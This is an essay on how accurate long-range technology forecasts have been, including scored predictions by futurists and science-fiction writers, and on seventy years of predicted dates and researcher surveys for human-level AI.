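People have been predicting technologies decades ahead for more than a century, and many of those forecasts can now be checked, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that a search for systematic evaluations of large sets of such forecasts found only a few, all with many of the same limitations. Most of the hit rates are between a third and a half, but they depend heavily on who scores the forecasts.

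### Hit rates

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better and were counted as accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

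About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field did better than about half. Kay (1998) observes in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field in which they would have expected too little.

It is hard to say whether 45% is a good result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" developments, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that this puts the less likely items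 at up to 83%, so the main hundred must have been above that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance.

A much larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), examined 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first IPCC report. The analysts could verify 435 of them. For a forecast with a single date, they allowed an error of 30% of its length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

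Numerical trends, qualitative trends, computer models and scenario exercises all clearly beat a random guess in Mullins's study, with success rates between 31% and 49%, compared with 21% for guessing. Forecasts obtained by asking experts succeeded only 17% of the time. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method did better than guessing, which the statistical test doesn't support. The test assumes that each method is at least as good as guessing, and Mullins counts a method as passing if the data don't refute that assumption. The expert forecasts passed because their success rate wasn't far enough below 21% to refute it.

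The study also concludes that long-range forecasts predict events too early as often as too late. That conclusion covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened at some point. The other 187 had no date to compare, so the analysis leaves out any forecasts of technologies that never arrive, which are the most over-optimistic.

Other samples give similar or better results. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports the highest accuracy, an average of 0.76 as judged by experts, for forecasts made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. This may be partly because military equipment takes decades to develop, so a well-informed writer could see some of it coming.

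These forecasters were mostly professionals. To test thoughtful amateurs, Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose people famous for their stories to avoid picking forecasters who were famous because they had been right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong, or ambiguous. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column adds the ambiguous cases and near misses to the total.

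| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, of the clear cases | Right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly even though some of his predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

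Karnofsky thinks this record looks "fine". He argues that if writers making casual guesses can be right about half the time on hard questions, people who study the future of AI seriously are worth listening to. But he admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that his judgement depends on how difficult the predictions look to him. Arb also rated difficulty. Asimov's record is impressive in the strictest category, difficult and dated predictions about technology itself, but it includes only ten predictions, of which five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous.

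### Why reviewers disagree

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are a useful case because so many people have scored them. He believes technological progress accelerates exponentially, and his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions into 172 and gave them to two groups of volunteers. One group gave ratings of true or weakly true 42% of the time, and the other 30%.

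Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, was even harsher. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited a list of his predictions as evidence that he was 86% accurate. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, the highest score of any futurist whose predictions were concrete enough to assess.

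Much of the gap comes from how leniently the forecasts are scored. In 2020 Armstrong published ratings by 34 volunteers of 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky combines "true" with "weakly true" and finds that false answers still outnumber true ones by almost three to one. Luu counts only "true", and gets 3 statements out of 105 by averaging the ratings and rounding. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to his review, uses the same data and finds 6 true statements if the median rating has to be 1, or 14 if the most common rating does. The same ratings therefore give a success rate of anywhere from 3% to 13%, even without counting "weakly true" as correct.

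Luu's strict reading leaves forecasters little room for excuses but, as the reply points out, it treats an event that came a year late the same as one that never came. The better standard depends on what the forecast is for. An investor who funded a product for 2009 needed the date to be right, and Kurzweil himself says bad timing is a major reason technology businesses fail. Someone deciding whether a technology deserves any thought at all can tolerate an error of several years.

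Whether a vague prediction came true can depend on how it is read. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant that small devices would take over many of the functions of computers, IEEE Spectrum observes that this had already happened when he said it, because people in the audience probably had smartphones in their pockets. He also predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and defended this prediction by saying that a few such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common.

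People who score their own predictions can interpret each one generously. A futurist who writes at Hinesight put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and was surprised when he reread Albright's much lower figure for Kahn and Wiener. Independent judges also differ, though by less. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten predictions that matched ones Arb had scored, the model gave seven the same score as Arb did, and its scoring was generally harsher.

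The number of predictions also depends partly on how statements are split, so the same book can be counted as containing 108 predictions or 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three statements all depend on a fourth, one mistake produces four failures. Someone who predicts faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers has mostly made the same prediction three times, so a score based on these 172 predictions is much less precise than one based on 172 independent predictions.

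Finally, reviewers choose different people to assess. The futurists on Luu's list had become known for sweeping visions, whereas Open Philanthropy picked the documents for Mullins partly for their analytical rigour. Luu chose his examples of good forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his public bets. Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. This is a good way to expose bad forecasts, but it would never have predicted a major change until the change was nearly certain.

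Luu found that the correct predictions on Kurzweil's list were mostly dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use and that no huge economic collapse would stop growth. Kurzweil's defenders say that a low hit rate is acceptable for someone who makes such bold predictions, which would be a fair defence if some of the bold ones had come true.

Luu and Karnofsky disagree less about the facts than their verdicts suggest. Neither gives any reason to trust a futurist who confidently names a date. Karnofsky makes the more modest claim that people sometimes make surprising predictions decades ahead and turn out to be right. That claim holds up despite Luu's criticism, although Luu's stricter scoring would count fewer successes. Even so, readers at the time may not have been able to tell which predictions would turn out right.

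### What improves accuracy

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have done best. In Mullins's study they succeeded 49% of the time, after the removal of a few outliers, compared with 31% for scenario exercises and 17% for expert opinion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. Some of that report's predictions were odd, such as that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, more than forty years after the bazooka was introduced. The trend forecasts came from only three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so the choice of document mattered about as much as the method. Still, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study by the same research group, tested nine attributes of about 300 technology forecasts and found that only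 the method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, which is consistent with Mullins's result, and short horizons beat long ones.

Mullins found no such effect of the horizon. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time and those of more than twenty years 36%. But the permitted error grew with the horizon, from three years on a ten-year forecast to nine on a thirty-year one, so longer forecasts could be much less precise and still count as successes. The study also included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it could not have detected an advantage for forecasts of two or three years.

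Accuracy also varies by subject. Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's sample, at 18%, while population forecasts reached 41%. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. Arb's data on the three novelists show the same pattern. Among the clear cases, Asimov was right on 73% of his predictions about what technology would be able to do, but on only 32% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Clarke's figures were 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's were 41% and 19%.

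The evidence on expertise conflicts. Wise found that general technical expertise helped at best weakly, and that expertise in the specific field did not help at all. Luu concludes that deep knowledge separates good forecasters from bad ones, and cites internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that foresaw how the web browser could become a more important platform than Windows. Wise's finding deserves more weight as a general rule, because Luu picked his examples after he knew the outcomes. But Luu shows convincingly that ignorance makes forecasts worse. For example, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the current annual gain at "almost a half a year", but it was about 0.2 years in the United States and about 0.3 years worldwide, where poor countries catching up raised the average.

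The best-tested trends are the falling costs of technologies. Two common formulas for them are a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data available at past dates and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

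The two formulas were close because production tended to grow exponentially. Suppose cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is total past production, and that *x* grows as *e*^(*gt*). Then cost is proportional to *e*^(−*wgt*), which falls by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. The formulas would give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changed. For both, the square root of the logarithmic error grew at a typical rate of 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer forecast horizons.

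Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how far to trust such a forecast. They assumed that each year's fall in cost is an average rate plus a random shock. In the simplest version, if the shocks have a typical size *s* and the forecaster has *m* years of data, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost *h* years ahead is

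*s* × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The *h* under the root accounts for the shocks that will accumulate, and *h*²/*m* for the error in estimating the average rate from limited data. For a hypothetical technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with shocks of 15% and twenty years of data, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of 1.8 after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. The trend puts the cost in twenty years at 12% of today's, with a typical range of 5% to 31%. Even with that wide range, a buyer can conclude that the technology will probably be far cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

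*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked older forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The model-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology.

Cost curves, however, only work for products that already exist and have a history of prices. People mostly keep long price records for products that succeeded, which probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. Cost curves also can't show what people will do with a cheaper product. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

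### Confident denials

Forecasters have also wrongly declared that something would not happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he was still thinking about it as he crossed a London street and saw how atoms might be made to yield power. Rutherford had been discussing protons, most of which miss the nucleus or are repelled by its positive charge. A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus would not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the process would sustain itself.

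Szilard patented the idea without knowing which element would work. In late 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago under Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor, nine years after the Leicester speech.

Clarke collected cases like this in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided them into two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept where they lead. His examples include scientists who could have calculated that flying machines or space rockets were possible but called them absurd. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in this group because he had not considered that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start.

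The distinction is useful because the two errors have different remedies. Forecasters can correct a failure of nerve at the time by checking the calculation. A failure of imagination involves facts that nobody has discovered yet, so the only protection is to leave some probability for unforeseen discoveries. But that advice applies to every unsolved problem, including those that will stay unsolved, and it gives no way to decide how much probability to leave. Clarke understood both errors, yet fewer than half of his own clear predictions came true.

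The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a technology can seem decades away even to the people who are about to create it. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers did it, and Fermi, who was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction was impossible, three years before he built one. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same cases, along with Rutherford's, in *The Precipice* (2020). He concludes more cautiously that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical about a technology, but that their record is not good enough to bet humanity's survival on.

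Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting? A reply to Ord and Yudkowsky*, largely shared their caution but objected to their evidence, because the cases are less clear than they seem. Wright spoke in frustration after a disappointing season of glider tests. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford did not mean what he said, since he had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on atomic energy. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten per cent, which was a reasonable forecast for all anyone can tell.

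The larger problem is selection. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, and nobody retells the story of a physicist who dismissed a machine that never worked. Suppose experts confidently rejected a number of technologies and five of them arrived anyway. We would have the same five anecdotes whether the experts had rejected ten technologies or a thousand, but their error rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. The anecdotes show that leading scientists sometimes wrongly dismiss a technology that is a few years away, but not how often. A reader needs to know how often to judge how much weight to give an eminent scientist who says AGI is far off.

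The same objection applies to the familiar jokes about flying cars and underwater cities. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are too optimistic, but notes that the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their inventors. A fair comparison needs a sample of forecasts that were not selected for being wrong. Wise's collection comes closest, and in it predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change.

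## Seventy years of predicted dates for human-level AI

Selection distorts the record of AI forecasts too. Writers who want to show that nobody can predict AI tend to quote the same few pioneers, whose predictions are famous because they failed. Those predictions are still worth examining because they went wrong in different ways, and some came closer than their reputation suggests. But judging AI forecasters in general requires a wider sample, such as a database of published dates or a survey of researchers.

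### The pioneers and a critic

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. No computer could reliably do so by then. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then said which was which. They mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. Turing's date was therefore up to 25 years too early.

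In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop wrote that a group of ten could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems of machine intelligence in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses this prediction and four others.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first AI programs, made predictions that are easier to check. In a 1957 talk prepared with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Both of Simon's predictions came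 true, but they took about forty years instead of ten.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which was plainly wrong. He also argued that people would still have jobs if this happened, because firms would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest. People did keep their jobs, but this didn't test his argument, because machines never became that capable in the time he predicted.

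Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. This is too vague to grade exactly, though few people would have called the problem solved thirty years later, in 1997. A better-known prediction appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him.

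The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an argument for his dates. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. If anything, he was too cautious about the hardware. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could match it. Neither machine had anything like human intelligence. Moravec also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so that prediction remains open until 2038.

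In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala argue that forecasters who rely on trends in computing power have to show that AI needs no new idea, and that many don't try. The paper compares finding such an idea to solving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians rarely tried to predict a date for.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said much earlier that the pioneers were deceiving themselves. His paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) argued that their early successes would not extend to ordinary human intelligence, which he thought depended on abilities that no set of formal rules could capture. He correctly predicted that progress would stall when most people in the field did not expect it to. But he was wrong about chess. He ridiculed the programs of the time, and a program written at MIT beat him in 1967. He could fairly reply that he had been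 describing the programs of 1965. However, he also argued that searching through possible moves could not replace the way strong players notice promising ones, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by search.

Some old predictions of human-level AI still look good. Ray Kurzweil, whose general record is mixed, has long said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Jones and Bergen's result suggests that he may be right, although their test used five-minute conversations and the bet he made in 2002 requires two-hour ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. That puts the median at about 2027. It is too early to score his forecast, but it looks much more reasonable now than it did then.

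People remember Legg's forecast now because events have moved towards it, and Simon's because events did not, so we can't conclude from this that Legg is the better forecaster.

### Ninety-five published dates

Armstrong and Sotala had a larger sample, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Wang and Potter searched the literature and recorded 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level abilities.

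Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. This made the predictions comparable but discarded any uncertainty the forecasters had expressed.

Experts' predictions were commonly fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala did not find this surprising, because research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting when AGI will arrive.

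They then tested two popular explanations of how people choose their dates. One is the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If dates were spread evenly over fifty years, about a fifth would fall within any ten-year window by chance, so this result doesn't support the law.

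The other explanation is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. This explanation fit the predictions better, but it describes only a tendency, since just 34 of the 95 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

Forecasters can keep predicting the same wait for AGI without reasoning badly. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. She will say there is an even chance of AGI within twenty years. If the discovery hasn't happened ten years later, and she has learned nothing else, she should say the same again. An unchanging wait does count against people who claim to be tracking steady progress towards AGI, because the wait they predict should get shorter.

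Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predicted no differently from everyone else, was mistaken because they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. They counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts, of which 34% and 39% respectively put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model or an argument, and not whether an expert had made it. An AI researcher who built a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's guess could count as an expert. Kurzweil was in both groups, and Darrach of *Life* was among the experts. Sotala and Armstrong agreed that this was an error.

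Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, as he warned, but people working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That may be because they know more about it, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or which group was more accurate.

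Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had placed human-level AI about as far in the future as the rest did. They suspected that later forecasters were making the same errors. They may be right, but the similarity is weak evidence, because a hunch of twenty years and a detailed model's estimate of twenty years look identical when only the number is recorded.

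### Surveys of AI researchers

People who publish a date are not typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI on when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. Among those who chose one of his five answers, 29% expected it within twenty years, and 71% chose fifty years or more (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Simon's optimism was not the consensus, even soon after he published it. Experts at a 2006 conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary were more pessimistic. When asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than fifty years and 41% said never.

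In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

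AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them about HLMI, a stricter standard because it covers every task. The table shows how many people replied to each survey and when they expected HLMI to become more likely than not.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
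| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

AI Impacts set a higher bar and asked different people, so the 21-year difference between the first two surveys does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic. AGI conference participants, who supplied 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 replies, gave a median of 2040, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050.

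The three AI Impacts rounds are easier to compare. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 date as 2059, and later papers changed it to 2060. The expected date had hardly moved in six years, even though the field had produced the first large language models in that time. Over about the next year, it moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

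The most likely cause of the shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, so some of the change could come from asking different people. Changes to the questions are a less likely cause, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical to those of 2022. If ChatGPT was the cause, forecasters were responding to evidence, as they should. But such a large shift after a single year's news also suggests that the 2022 date rested on very little evidence.

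The wording of the survey question has an effect of about the same size. Some respondents name the year by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. Others give the chance that it will exist within a fixed period, such as ten or twenty years. The two versions should produce the same curve, but answers to the second tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to fifteen years. These effects can't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, because both rounds used both versions, but they are a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate.

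A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year in the past. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends showing the range of answers. It also suggests, more tentatively, combining the HLMI and full-automation questions into one forecast, which would move the headline date later.

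The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, and those with strong views about AI's future may have been more willing to take the survey. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the results, calculated that the organisers had paid participants about $138,000 in total, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead and offering each of them $100, to get a higher response rate for less money.

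Müller and Bostrom's groups give a rough idea of how much nonresponse could matter. The response rate was 65% among participants in the AGI conferences and only 10% among members of the Greek association, but the groups' medians were just ten years apart. This is modestly reassuring, but the comparison includes only people who replied, so it is not direct evidence of what the others thought.

### Predictions that have fallen due

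The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, some of which have been reached. In 2016 researchers expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. AI reached the translation milestone roughly on time. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, several years early. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by around 2027. A year later, when the best models could arguably already do this, they moved the date to 2025.

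The largest error so far comes from the 2024 round, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof that its AI agents had found and a computer had checked. An event that the researchers expected to take about thirty years therefore took less than two.

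Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. A forecaster who gives the event the same chance every year, and an even chance of happening by 2054, gives it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026. The surveys cover dozens of milestones, so one or two surprises of that size would be normal even for excellent forecasters. The whole pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the essays and the Python programs also came early. But these surprises were not independent, because language models improved faster than most researchers expected, and that one error affected many of their forecasts.

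Researchers can also be much too early. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. Hinton helped invent modern neural networks, but he was predicting what would happen to an occupation, which depends on much more than how well a machine reads scans.

### The argument from past failure

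Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. Many sceptics see this as continuing a pattern that began with Simon. They argue that forecasts of AGI have always failed, so today's will fail too.

"Always" is an exaggeration, since only 15 of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions had failed when they wrote, and most of the others were for dates still to come. Predictions that human-level AI would not arrive by a certain year also belong in the record. Most of the people Michie polled in 1972 were right not to expect it by 1992.

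The 15 failed predictions amount to one piece of evidence about when AGI will arrive, because they all failed for the same reason: AGI had not arrived. If 15 passengers guess that a train will come at various times before noon, and it doesn't, all 15 are wrong, but they have learned only that the train did not come before noon. Tom Davidson already accounted for AGI's absence in his calculation, and it lowered the annual chance of AGI only slightly. Counting the failed predictions as well would count the same evidence twice.

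The failed predictions are a reason to distrust forecasters who say AGI is near, but not a reason to believe it is far away. Suppose Elena gives AGI a 20% chance within twenty years, and then a well-known researcher announces that it will come within that time. If such researchers are equally likely to say this whether or not it is true, the announcement is no evidence either way, and Elena should stay at 20%. To go down to 5%, she would have to believe that they are almost five times as likely to say it when it is false as when it is true, and nothing in the record suggests that.

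The argument also relies on evidence that would be the same in 2026 whether AGI were two years away or two hundred. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it would already have arrived must be false. Similarly, someone writing a history of powered flight in 1902 could have described an unbroken series of failures, a year before the Wright brothers flew.

Sceptics have a better argument when they can name a cause of past errors and show that it still operates. Simon had seen programs prove theorems and play games, and he expected the rest of human ability to follow. Moravec later observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Someone who concludes from the Navier–Stokes result that AI will soon do any job could be repeating Simon's mistake, depending on what current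 systems can do. Simon's programs could not hold a conversation or write software, so their failure to lead to AGI within twenty years is weak evidence about systems that can.

The sceptics' induction works no better in the other direction. An optimist could argue that, since school essays, Python programs and the solution of a famous mathematical problem came earlier than researchers expected, HLMI should also come before the researchers' date of 2047. But language models turned out to be good at all of those tasks, whereas HLMI requires machines to be better than people at everything, including whatever language models are worst at.

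The record supports less confidence in any date, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should widen their uncertainty dramatically. Greater uncertainty can make early dates more likely, though sceptics often cite it as a reason to dismiss them. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for the arrival of AGI follow a bell curve centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of ten years. She gives AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2036. If she learns that forecasters are usually overconfident and widens the standard deviation to 25 years, the chance rises to about 9%, even after she rules out the years that have already passed.

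## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been since 2021

Recent forecasts are easier to check for overconfidence, and for errors in either direction, than old ones. Since 2021, several organisers have collected forecasts with probabilities and short deadlines, often about the best score an AI system would get on a test by a certain date. Most of these groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress, while people whose individual predictions made news more often overestimated it.

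### A score that jumped in a day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. He offered a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the best system got 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the best system got 68%. Their forecasts had given scores that high a very low probability. AI also did slightly better than they expected on a video benchmark, but slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

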